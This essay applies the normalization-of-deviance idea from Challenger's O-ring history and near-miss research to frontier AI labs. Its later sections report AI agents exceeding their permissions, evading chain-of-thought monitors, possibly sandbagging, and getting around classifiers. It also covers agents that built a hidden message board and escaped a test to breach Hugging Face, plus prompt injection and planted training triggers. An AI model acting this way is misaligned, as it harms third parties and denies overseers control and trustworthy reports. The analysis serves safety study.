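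### What 24 safe flights can prove

Suppose that every flight has the same chance, p, of ending in disaster, and that the outcome of one flight has no effect on the next. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is then (1 − p)^24. To find out how large p could be, statisticians usually look for the value at which such a run would happen only 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − p)^24 equal to 0.05 gives:

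p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the shuttle's record could not rule out a failure rate of 11.7 percent, or more than one flight in nine. To rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000, NASA would have needed about 3,000 flights without a loss. At nine flights a year, its pace in 1985, that would have taken more than three centuries.

Nobody at NASA thought the failure rate was 11.7 percent, of course, because engineers also know things from designing and testing a machine. Bayes' rule is a way to combine such prior beliefs with a flight record. Suppose engineers find a flaw and can't tell whether it is nearly harmless, destroying one flight in 1,000, or dangerous, destroying one in 25. They start out thinking that both are equally likely. With the nearly harmless flaw, 24 flights would all land safely 97.6 percent of the time. With the dangerous flaw, they would do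 so 37.5 percent of the time. After 24 safe flights, the chance that the flaw is dangerous is therefore:

(0.5 × 0.375) ÷ (0.5 × 0.375 + 0.5 × 0.976) ≈ 0.28

The engineers should feel a bit better, since the chance of the dangerous flaw has fallen from 50 percent to 28 percent. It would take 74 safe flights to bring it below 5 percent. More than a third of programmes with the flaw would get through 24 flights unharmed, and their engineers would have the same record.

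The figure of 1 in 25 is realistic for rockets of this kind. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman's appendix to the Presidential Commission's report, cites a study by NASA's range safety officer that counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets. That is about 1 in 25, but it includes the early flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature rocket. The shuttle had two boosters, so its risk per launch would again be about 1 in 25.

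Both calculations assume that conditions stay the same from flight to flight, and on the shuttle they did not. NASA had flown only 15 times since it adopted a stronger leak check for the field joints, and that check made damage more common. Counting only those 15 flights instead of all 24 raises the upper bound from 11.7 to 18 percent. The O-rings had also been at 53°F or warmer on every flight. NASA had no flights at 31°F, so its record set no upper bound for a launch at that temperature. An AI lab that judges a new model by the safe record of an older one has a similar problem.

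The calculations also assume that failures are independent. That is less plausible in cold weather, because a cold night chills every joint on both boosters at once, including the backup O-rings.

### Feynman and the missing safety factor

Feynman found that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle as high as about 1 in 100, while management put it as low as 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that if management's figure were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

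Twenty-four safe flights could do little to settle this disagreement. If the chance of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100 per flight, the program would get through 24 flights safely 79 percent of the time, and if it was 1 in 100,000, almost always. Someone who started out thinking the two figures equally likely should have been only 56 percent confident in the managers' figure by January 1986. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, about 1 in 68.

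NASA officials argued that the record of uncrewed rockets did not apply to a crewed vehicle, whose chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

The estimates did not always divide neatly between engineers and managers. For the shuttle's main engines, which burned liquid fuel, Feynman collected these figures:

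| Who made the estimate | Chance that the main engines cause a mission failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer who consulted for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Feynman | 1 in 500 or worse |

Feynman based his own figure on the engines' serious failures, about 16 in 250,000 seconds of running, with 13 in the first half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. An engine ran for about 500 seconds on each flight, so this came to one surprise in 500 flights for each engine, not counting the problems engineers already knew about.

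Richard Feynman was most scathing about how NASA reasoned from damage that had not caused a disaster. On a cold flight in January 1985, erosion reached a third of an O-ring's radius. In the laboratory, an O-ring failed only when engineers cut it one full radius deep. NASA officials concluded they had "a safety factor of three", and Thiokol made much the same argument when it approved Challenger's launch.

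Feynman called this a strange use of the term "safety factor". When engineers give a bridge a safety factor of three, they build it to carry three times the expected load, in case the load is heavier or the steel weaker than they thought. If the expected load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. The O-rings were not supposed to erode, so any erosion meant the design had failed.

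The factor of three measured how far the last flight had been from disaster. Judging whether the next flight might be three times worse required knowing why erosion varied so much from joint to joint, which nobody fully understood. Thiokol had a mathematical model of erosion, but Feynman noted that its developers had partly fitted it to data instead of deriving it from physics. Some data points were twice as high as the fitted curve, so he thought erosion of twice the prediction would have been unsurprising. The nozzle O-ring that failed in April 1985 had eroded by more than that.

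Feynman's comparison to Russian roulette is slightly unfair to NASA, which did not know its odds and could learn a little about them from each safe flight. A roulette player already knows how many bullets are in the gun, and so learns nothing about the odds by surviving.

The main engines worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, but Feynman examined them to see whether the trouble went beyond the boosters. He found a similar history in the turbine blades of a fuel pump. NASA seems to have begun with a rule it shared with the FAA, which required two sample engines to each run without failure for twice the time NASA wanted to certify. The FAA counted a cracked blade as a failure.

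NASA then found cracks in blades that had run for the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and it set the limit for all such blades at the same 1,375 seconds. When people objected that this gave up the factor of two, NASA cited one turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without cracking, since half of that is 1,900, which is above the limit. But two other turbines that had run for at least 3,800 seconds had 17 cracked blades between them. Finally, NASA began to count only a completely broken blade as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed.

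The cracked engine blades are an especially useful case because, unlike the O-rings and the foam, they drew attention without causing an accident. The case suggests that lowering standards was a wider habit at NASA, though it also shows that the habit need not end in disaster. Engineers worked hard on the blades, and a new design seemed to have stopped the cracking.

Feynman found no sign that people were gradually fooling themselves about the shuttle's flight software, although it belonged to the same agency and had the same launch schedule. A separate team took the role of a customer and tried to break each new version. Everyone treated any error that team found as very serious, even though no shuttle had flown with it. A failed test therefore counted as a failure, unlike O-ring damage on a shuttle that landed safely, which counted as experience. Even so, managers had recently suggested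 cutting back the tests because they seemed unnecessary after so many successes.

Feynman could not decide why management's estimates were so low. Managers might have wanted to assure the government that the shuttle was safe in order to keep their funding, or they might have sincerely believed their figures. Vaughan later tried to separate roughly these two explanations.

### The flights missing from the chart

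NASA had more evidence to use than its count of safe landings. Feynman argued that a fairly dangerous machine will usually have problems and near failures before it is lost, and that engineers can learn from them. The O-ring damage followed a pattern that could have served as such a warning, but it was visible only when flights without damage were included in the comparison.

NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 of the 24 flights. By the count that statisticians normally use, seven of these flights had erosion or blow-by in a field joint, at temperatures of 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. In that list, damage seems to occur at any temperature. The debate on the eve of the launch turned on just the coldest and the warmest of these flights. The Presidential Commission showed how different things look with the undamaged flights included:

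| Temperature | Flights | Flights with damage in a field joint |
|---|---|---|
| Below 65°F | 4 | 4 |
| Above 65°F | 19 | 3 |

If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones only about 1 time in 250. The stronger leak check does not explain the pattern either. In the 15 flights after NASA introduced it for field joints, damage occurred on all four flights below 65°F but only two of the 11 above.

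Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, worked out what the earlier flights implied for Challenger. They used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how the chance of an event changes with some other quantity. Fitting it to the number of damaged primary O-rings among the six field joints on each flight gives this curve:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156 × t

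Here p is the chance that any one of the six O-rings suffers damage, and t is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit. The chance is about 3 percent at 75°F, 26 percent at 53°F and 82 percent at 31°F. Damage does not always lead to failure, so Dalal and colleagues also estimated the risk that a field joint would fail catastrophically, which was at least 13 percent at 31°F. If NASA had waited until it was 60°F, the risk would have fallen to about 2 percent.

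These figures are uncertain because the statisticians had to extend the curve 22 degrees below the coldest flight, using data from a handful of damaged joints. They also knew which variable to examine because they were writing after the accident. But ordinary methods were enough to show that the cold was a serious concern. A National Academies committee that reviewed NASA's hazard analysis after the accident also used the O-rings as a worked example of trend analysis.

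Even if the engineers had presented the 13 percent estimate that night, it would have implied that the launch would probably succeed, since seven out of eight launches at that risk end safely. If the flight had ended safely, Challenger would have become the 25th success, and NASA would have added 31°F to its experience base.

Edward Tufte, an expert on the visual display of data, blamed the engineers' charts. According to Vice's *Could Better Data Design Have Prevented Challenger?*, he objected that they arranged the O-ring data by launch date instead of temperature. This made it almost impossible for decision-makers to see that a launch below 66°F would probably involve O-ring "failure". "Failure" is too strong a word, since all four earlier flights below 66°F returned safely, though with damaged O-rings. When Tufte replotted the data by temperature, the danger of the cold became much easier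 to see.

Roger Boisjoly and several co-authors replied that Thiokol's engineers lacked the data to draw Tufte's graph. The engineers knew the O-ring temperatures for only two of the flights and four ground test firings. Boisjoly had asked for the launch temperatures in September 1985, in a long list of things that might explain the damage, but received none of them. Air temperatures would not have been enough anyway, because a booster warms up slowly. At launch on the cold flight in January 1985, the air had reached 64°F, but the O-rings were still at 53°F. Boisjoly and his co-authors accused Tufte of mixing air and O-ring temperatures in one graph.

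They also thought Tufte had plotted the wrong thing. His graph combined erosion, heating and blow-by into a single damage score, but the engineers were mainly afraid of blow-by. They had not considered the warm October flight a real counterexample, because its soot was light grey and covered a much shorter arc than the black soot from January.

Boisjoly's side is right about that evening. The engineers had a few hours to prepare, and it would be unfair to blame them for leaving out numbers they had asked for and never got. Tufte's criticism applies better to NASA and Thiokol as organizations. They had a year after the cold flight to compile the temperatures, but hardly anyone thought temperature important enough to do it.

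Tufte probably also expected too much of his graph. Robert Lund had looked for proof that the motor would fail, and a graph of O-ring damage from flights that had all landed safely would not have provided it.

### Near misses that feel like successes

The arithmetic shows how much people should learn from a run of safe outcomes, and psychologists have tested what they actually learn, mostly by studying near misses. These are events that could have caused serious harm but did not, partly by luck.

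Much of this research comes from Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Both groups rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and rated the manager whose mission failed lower. They judged the decisions largely by their outcomes, even though luck had kept the near miss from becoming a failure.

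In a second set of studies, people who were told about earlier near misses chose a riskier option over a safer one more often than people who weren't. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether this was just Bayesian updating, which might be reasonable, and concluded that people felt less at risk without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. If that is right, teaching engineers the arithmetic may not help much, because an engineer can quote the correct odds and still stop worrying about failure.

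The researchers similarly found that people who had heard about earlier near misses with floods were less likely to buy flood insurance, even if they had a special interest in risk and natural disasters.

A near miss can also make people more careful. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that the effect depends on whether people see the event as a disaster that did not happen or as one that almost did. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls the first kind a resilient near miss and the second a vulnerable one. If a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a city, for example, residents who conclude that the city is safe prepare less for the next storm, while those who focus on the harm that nearly occurred prepare more. Dillon, Tinsley and Burns (2014) drew the same contrast in *Near‐Misses and Future Disaster Preparedness*.

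In January 1985, hot gas reached a secondary O-ring. An engineer could conclude from the damage that the backup had worked, or that a single rubber ring had saved the crew. NASA's top-level review accepted the first view, and Boisjoly leaned towards the second.

Most of these experiments used written scenarios with no real danger, so it matters whether the effect also appears in practice. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) examined American airlines from 1990 to 2007, statistically comparing each with itself over time. Airlines became safer after accidents, whether their own or other companies', and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger.

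O-ring damage was closer to the second kind. The shuttle landed normally, and nobody saw the damage until workers took the boosters apart. The airline study is observational, so it cannot fully separate the effect of a near miss from other changes at an airline. But it examined real companies with a strong interest in avoiding crashes, and found that they still missed the less obvious warnings.

Not every experiment has found complacency. In *The day after the disaster* (2022), Liang, Rakow and colleagues combined data from seven experiments in which 841 students played a computer game. In each of 400 rounds, a player chose a house in one of three villages, only one of which was safe. Houses in the other two earned more points in an ordinary round, but disasters sometimes struck there, and the owners of the affected houses lost a lot of points. A map showed players which houses had been hit.

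When a disaster hit a player's neighbours but missed the player, the chance that the player would move house rose by 8 percentage points in one risky village and 14 in the other, which are small effects of about 0.3 standard deviations. When the disaster hit the player's own house, the chance rose by 45 and 53 points. So near misses made players slightly more cautious, and actual losses affected them far more. Yet 261 players were hit at least three times, which means they kept going back to the risky villages even after losses.

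This result may be compatible with what Dillon and Tinsley found, although it looks like the opposite. Players could see the ruined houses next door, which would encourage them to see the event as a disaster that almost happened to them. Not all of the moves were cautious, since every house in a village carried the same risk and a player who moved down the street paid a fee without becoming safer. The game also displayed the exact odds throughout, so neither a near miss nor a direct hit gave players a reason to change their minds.

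Evidence from other settings is mixed. Dillon describes a study by the geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two hurricanes in 1996. Many people in South Carolina had evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead, but this false alarm had only a minor effect on their decisions about Hurricane Fran later that year. Research on farm accidents is even less clear. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a study of agricultural students in Ireland, reviews earlier work in which near misses made some farmers more careful and others less so. It cites three studies for both conclusions.

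So near misses do not always make people complacent. Complacency seems most likely when the harm is out of sight and people can credit the system with handling the problem, which describes the O-rings and the foam quite well. But participants in the experiments read a short scenario or played a game for about an hour, whereas Thiokol's engineers worked on the same joint for years, wrote reports defending it and had colleagues who agreed with them. That history could have made them more complacent than the participants, or their expertise could have protected them.

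Organizations may be able to change how their staff respond to near misses. In further experiments, business students and NASA managers and contractors examined near misses more critically when subtly reminded of accountability, of a project's importance and of the need to avoid risk. ScienceBlog's *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports a similar result from a study of NASA's safety climate co-authored by Peter Madsen, who also worked on the airline study. People at NASA recognised more near misses when the agency emphasised a project's significance and when leaders stressed safety over goals such as efficiency. But NASA's engineers recognised the O-ring damage after nearly every flight in 1985 and kept recommending launches.

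## What would the same process look like in a frontier AI lab?

An AI model has no rubber seals to inspect, so anyone applying Vaughan's theory to a lab must first decide what would count as damage. The closest match is a concerning behaviour, meaning conduct that the developer did not want and that bears on safety. A model might deceive its user, for example, or get around a restriction on what it may access. Most other parts of the shuttle story have a counterpart too, though some fit badly:

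| On the shuttle | In an AI lab | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly: hot gas erodes an O-ring | A model gets around a restriction to finish a task | Well, once the lab has noticed |
| Original standard: no hot gas on the O-rings | The limit on that behaviour before the lab granted any exception | Poorly, because many behaviours never had a numerical limit |
| Flight Readiness Review | Evaluations, the system card and the meeting that approves a release | Fairly well |
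| Waiver | A decision to release a model that misses a stated requirement | Only where someone wrote a requirement |
| Launch | First use inside the company, then release to customers | Loosely, because one release leads to millions of uses |

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. If leadership rejected a safeguard and released the model anyway, that would be roughly equivalent to a waiver. But the framework's thresholds are based on a model's capabilities, such as hacking, not on how often it misbehaves. A model could therefore misbehave more than its predecessor without crossing a threshold or needing a waiver.

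A model's launch date is also hard to define. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) says the company used Claude Mythos Preview widely in-house before giving it to a small set of outside customers. The update covers the risk that a model might sabotage the lab's own work. For that risk, the launch is the first day of internal use, so a review timed to public release would come too late. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI had an alignment evaluation that could block internal use. How well such a check prevents drift depends on whether the lab keeps the passing score fixed when a promising model misses it.

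### Judging a model by the one before

Labs often describe a new model's behaviour by comparing it with an older model's. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported a "comparably low rate" of misaligned behaviour (conduct the model's developers did not intend) to Opus 4.5. Anthropic later described Mythos 5 as "roughly comparable" to Opus 4.8, and Mythos 5.1 as a "slight regression" from Opus 5 but an improvement on Mythos 5.

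Comparing a new model with the previous one makes sense because nobody has an absolute scale for misbehaviour, the tests keep changing, and staff know how the old model behaved in use. The comparison can also show real progress, but it can't show how far a model is from the original standard. Anthropic judged the overall risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 used nearly the same words. A long series of such verdicts could start out true and continue after the risk is no longer low.

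An invented example shows how quickly a limit can move this way. Suppose a lab's written standard is that its model must never override a restriction. In tests, a new model does so in 1 percent of runs, where a run is one task from start to finish. The overrides look harmless, so the lab grants an exception and releases the model. At each of the next six releases, the lab accepts any rate up to 1.25 times the previous model's, and each new model's rate reaches that maximum.

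| Invented lab | Override rate it accepts | Overrides expected in a test of 2,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original standard | 0 | 0 |
| First exception | 1.00% | 20 |
| Release 1 | 1.25% | 25 |
| Release 2 | 1.56% | 31 |
| Release 3 | 1.95% | 39 |
| Release 4 | 2.44% | 49 |
| Release 5 | 3.05% | 61 |
| Release 6 | 3.81% | 76 |

The final rate is 1% × 1.25^6, or about 3.8 percent. In a test of 2,000 runs, the first step would be a rise from 20 overrides to 25, which could easily be chance. By the usual statistical test, none of the later steps would be significant either, not even the last, from 61 to 76. The reviewers could honestly write "no significant change" six times. Comparing the last model with the first, 76 overrides against 20, would have left no doubt that the rate had risen.

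Meanwhile the lab gains customers. If they ran the first model 1 million times and run the last one 50 million times, the expected number of overrides rises from 10,000 to about 1.9 million. Most of that increase comes from growth in use. Even at a constant rate of 1 percent, the lab would have 500,000 overrides, and it would have had to cut the rate to 0.02 percent to keep the number at 10,000. NASA didn't have this problem, because even in 1985 the shuttle flew only nine times.

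The example assumes the worst at every step. Real rates sometimes fall too, and a lab that required each model to be at least as good as the last would tighten its limit whenever a model improved.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, sees a similar problem in how Anthropic rates dangerous capabilities. Each model scores a bit higher than the last, and then the company decides whether the score crosses a threshold. In one biology exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the new model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Mowshowitz agreed that this was not enough to trigger the next threshold, but asked what number would have been enough and remarked, "The frog continues to boil." The complaint is about the missing limit rather than the release itself, since Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's method usually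 leads to good decisions.

### Known issues, backups and quiet deployments

Before the Columbia accident, NASA could call foam damage "in-family" if it had seen the same kind before. A lab can do something similar by filing a behaviour under a known issue. To finish difficult tasks, models sometimes use access keys they shouldn't, delete files or violate security boundaries. Anthropic calls this "overeagerness", according to *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research. The essay speculates that this behaviour is part of a more general tendency to seek apparent success, which sounds much worse than the excess enthusiasm that "overeagerness" implies.

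Sometimes a category reflects a real difference. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that its monitoring had caught occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately. These occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of the model outputs it monitored. Anthropic found that the model was trying to complete the user's task, not pursue a goal of its own, which would be much more worrying. Still, if a model breaks into a company's server, the company suffers the same damage either way. The category becomes dangerous when people apply an old judgment about mild cases to a worse one. NASA did this in 1985, when it cited its decision about ordinary O-ring erosion to justify accepting blow-by.

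Backups can have a similar effect. Using several layers of protection is good engineering, but people may start to excuse failures in the main layer because a backup exists, and forget to check whether the backup works. Anthropic, for example, checks its training tasks for flaws that would reward cheating. It has not measured how well this check works and knows that some bad tasks got through. So it also monitors training and uses a "backup mitigation" called inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions openly permit a bad behaviour so that the model is less likely to learn it as a general habit. None of this is drift in itself, but it would become drift if the backup became the reason for not improving the check.

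A backup protection at OpenAI has become weaker. The company regards alignment, a model's own tendency to behave as intended, as its main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. Its monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra could control its chain of thought better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes could. The system card, as quoted by the news outlet Transformer, said that if the model tried covertly to sandbag, or do badly on purpose, OpenAI "would likely be unable to catch it".

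OpenAI published this weakness on the day it released the model, and in its tests the main protection had improved. But both protections could fail together, as both O-rings could in the cold, because a more capable model may be better both at getting around a restriction and at hiding that it has done so. The weaker monitoring also makes some of the encouraging results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra probably did behave better, since other tests suggest the same, but a model that hid more of its misbehaviour would also receive fewer flags.

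A lab can also treat past deployments without a disaster as evidence that the next one will be safe. Anthropic did this quite carefully for Mythos Preview. It argued that its earlier models were too poor at concealment to hide dangerous goals through so much use, so it would have expected warning signs if they had such goals. It saw none, which suggests that its training methods tend to produce models without dangerous goals. Anthropic gave this argument less weight than it had before, because Mythos Preview was a bigger jump in capability than earlier releases. On the eve of the Challenger launch, Mulloy cited 24 successful flights but made no similar allowance for the cold.

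However, the argument depends on the older models being bad at hiding their goals. A model that could hide them would leave the same clean record as one with nothing to hide. As models improve, the record becomes weaker evidence even as it grows longer, and a lab that kept treating it as equally strong evidence would be drifting.

### Barkett and colleagues' case

In a September 2026 paper, Barkett and colleagues make the most developed argument that labs are already at risk. They find four mechanisms in both AI development and earlier disasters: production pressure, false assurance from prior success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight. In their view, NASA had mature procedures when it drifted and Boeing had five decades of experience with the 737, while the labs are young companies facing all four mechanisms at once.

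The production pressure comes from competition between a handful of labs and from the rivalry between the United States and China. Barkett and colleagues claim that this pressure has reversed the burden of proof, as at NASA, so that people who argue for caution must overcome people who argue for speed, but they have little direct evidence for this. Three of the four works they cite date from 2014 to 2018, before the present race to sell AI models began, so those works cannot describe how today's labs decide on a release.

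"False assurance" is their term for labs treating good test scores as evidence of safety, and then treating an uneventful deployment as proof that both the model and the tests were sound. Each release without an incident makes it harder to argue for stricter standards. They cite the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems, as a sign that the worry is no longer hypothetical.

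They argue that AI labs have structural secrecy because safety teams, product teams and leaders have different information and incentives, so a researcher's concern may never reach the people who decide on a release. They cite safety researchers who quit and said publicly that products had come before safety. But those researchers describe a conflict over priorities, in which leaders may have heard the concern and overruled it. That fits Charles Perrow's view of Challenger, in which managers used their power, better than it fits Vaughan's.

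They consider the erosion of oversight perhaps the most advanced of the four. Labs write their own safety frameworks, run the evaluations and enforce the results, much as Boeing employees did a large part of the certification work that the FAA was supposed to oversee. Knowledge of the newest models also builds up inside the labs, so outsiders fall further behind each year. The comparison with Boeing is fair, but "erosion" is an odd word because the paper also calls AI governance "embryonic", and oversight that hardly existed cannot have eroded. Some outside rules have even grown. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to show how its practices fit a California law on frontier AI and a code of practice under the European Union's AI Act, although its own Preparedness Framework remains the foundation.

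Barkett and colleagues acknowledge limits to their argument. The full record of normalization exists only after a disaster, so they can show only that conditions in AI are consistent with it, and "consistency is not proof". The departures and rewritten safety policies could also come from organizations learning under difficult conditions, and they suggest using the history of policy revisions to distinguish normalization from learning. They also admit to mixing companies with governments, whose incentives differ. They accept that people in AI know much more about these risks than people at NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage, but they doubt that awareness is enough.

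Another limit they mention is that an engineer can measure a damaged O-ring, whereas it is often unclear whether a model's behaviour is an anomaly. They think this makes matters worse, "since what cannot be seen cannot be corrected". This does make AI more dangerous, but it also weakens their diagnosis, because nobody can come to accept a deviation they have not noticed.

### "It worked last time"

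In December 2025, security researcher Johann Rehberger made a narrower argument on his blog, Embrace The Red. His post *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* is about companies that build products on language models and gradually come to trust whatever the models produce.

Rehberger starts from the computer security rule that designers should treat a language model's output as untrusted, and put access checks and other controls between the model and anything it could damage. The model can make mistakes, and an attacker can take control of it by hiding instructions in a web page or email that it reads, a technique known as prompt injection. Yet Rehberger sees more and more products that let the output trigger consequential actions directly. Usually nothing goes wrong, and companies relax or drop human oversight because "it worked last time". Shortcuts they meant to be temporary become the new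 baseline.

There have been warnings, including Rehberger's examples of AI agents that formatted hard drives, created random issues on the software site GitHub and wiped a production database. The larger fear is that an attacker could plant a hidden trigger in a model's training data. Because many products depend on a few models, one such trigger could affect them all on the same day, and people would have seen no hint of it in a long record of safe use.

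This argument starts from a firmer standard than Barkett and colleagues' does. Security engineers distrusted outside input long before language models existed, so a product that skips the checks departs from a rule its makers could have known. But Rehberger writes that developers who leave their products open to prompt injection either don't know about the problem or accept it. Only acceptance would be normalization of deviance, since not knowing is an ordinary mistake that a clear warning might correct.

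In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a short post about the essay, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused a loss that made headlines.

### Where the comparison with NASA breaks down

Thiokol's design made it obvious that an eroded O-ring was a deviation. A model's behaviour comes out of training rather than a part-by-part design, and its developers discover it afterwards. Anthropic's written constitution describes how Claude should act, but it does not settle how many lapses in a million are too many.

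Many of the most alarming behaviours also come from staged experiments, as *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out. Researchers give a model a goal and then add a threat of shutdown or a chance to escape oversight. Anthropic runs simulations of this kind to look for bad behaviour, and has published cases of AI agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. An O-ring that fails in a rig built to break it has not deviated from anything, but it is less clear what to conclude about a model that misbehaves in a simulation designed to provoke misbehaviour. The lack of a specification makes drift both harder to prove and more likely, since a lab with no fixed limit will tend to use its own recent record as the limit.

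AI also produces far more anomalies. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), an outside test environment had given the models internet access by mistake. The company found the incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed some. In August, after preparing transcripts to share with the independent evaluator METR, Anthropic discovered a fourth incident, which had happened in January. With so many transcripts to read, a serious event can go unnoticed for months, and small ones can easily become routine.

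But large numbers also let a lab measure things NASA had to guess. NASA had only a handful of cool-weather flights to learn from, whereas a lab can test a model on the same situation thousands of times and change one detail. This would make drift easier to catch than it was at NASA, provided the lab keeps its old tests and compares new results with the earliest ones.

Each model is also partly new, so a lab can try to train a bad behaviour out of the next one, whereas NASA took 32 months to produce a redesigned booster joint. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is the opposite of normalization, because OpenAI turned an accident into a check and then fixed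 the behaviour it measured. However, a score of zero on one test does not rule out similar behaviour in other situations, and because each model is partly new, its predecessors' safe record is weaker evidence that it is safe.

The most encouraging difference is that labs publish their concerns before a disaster forces them to. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* with an internal review and an independent one by METR. They judged the risk of a misaligned model contributing to a catastrophe to be very low but "not fully negligible". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz wrote that the company's 186-page report of August 2026 revealed some rather alarming things that Anthropic did not have to disclose. Outsiders can compare the company's reports to see whether the language is changing, which makes drift less likely to go unnoticed.

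However, disclosure does not stop a release. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk above "very low" in the August report because of the recent incidents, even though it thought its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating. Raising a rating because of uncertainty is good practice, but NASA also gave the booster joint a more serious rating in 1982 and then kept flying with a waiver.

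## Did OpenAI accept warning signs before the Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had noticed some of the behaviour behind the breach as early as late May, and at least once they investigated it and let the test continue. This looks a lot like NASA flying with damaged O-rings, but the evidence supports some parts of Vaughan's explanation much better than others.

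### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI meant most of its agents to work separately, and for many tasks it had cut off their internet access. In May, some agents began leaving notes for one another in an internal service for installing software, and the notes grew into an unauthorised message board. The technical report that OpenAI published on August 26 gives this sequence:

| Date | Who knew what | What they decided |
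|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | Unknown, but training and testing continued |
| June 27 | On-call staff traced a security alert to a hacking test whose agents were using the message board | The test did not need to stop |
| July 4–6 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of the software service | Take the service offline, close the known holes and rebuild it |
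| July 7 | The leaders of that response knew about the takeover but not the message board | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| July 11–13 | Nobody at OpenAI knew that its agents were inside Hugging Face's systems | None |
| July 19–20 | Staff investigated an alert about OpenAI's own network and found a link to Hugging Face | Stop the tests and tell Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI's leaders knew that its models were responsible | Tell the public |

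The decision to resume testing on July 7 probably mattered most. By the end of the next day, agents were back on the internet and had built a new message board.

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had attacked it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI discovered its own role a few days later because agents had also been attacking its network, which set off the alert on July 19.

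OpenAI's tools raised alarms on June 27 and July 5, and people looked into them, so better alarms alone would not have been enough. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concluded that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate because the company did not learn of the breach until a week after it happened. That criticism is fair for the days of the breach itself.

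Almost everything public about the decisions in May and June comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research investigated independently, but virtually all their data came from July 7 to 13, the period OpenAI had chosen (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They learned a lot about the agents, about 1,200 of which used the new message board and 700 of which joined the attack, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies. They also did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, so they could not check its account of the earlier warnings.

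Jackson and Ford (2026) called these limits "terrifying" in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*. The limits are severe for a study of human decisions, because OpenAI has published no messages or notes from the staff who handled the June alert. Vaughan could compare the memories of NASA's engineers with charts they had drawn before the accident.

### What the leaders of the response did not know

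Structural secrecy fits the record well. On June 27, responders connected the alert to the message board. Eight days later, the leaders handling the outage did not know the board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered. OpenAI's account contains no sign that anyone hid it from them.

The ignorance of OpenAI's leaders was in one way worse than that of NASA's. Senior NASA managers knew that O-rings were coming back damaged, but the information that reached them didn't convey how serious the damage was. OpenAI's leaders did not know the basic fact or its significance.

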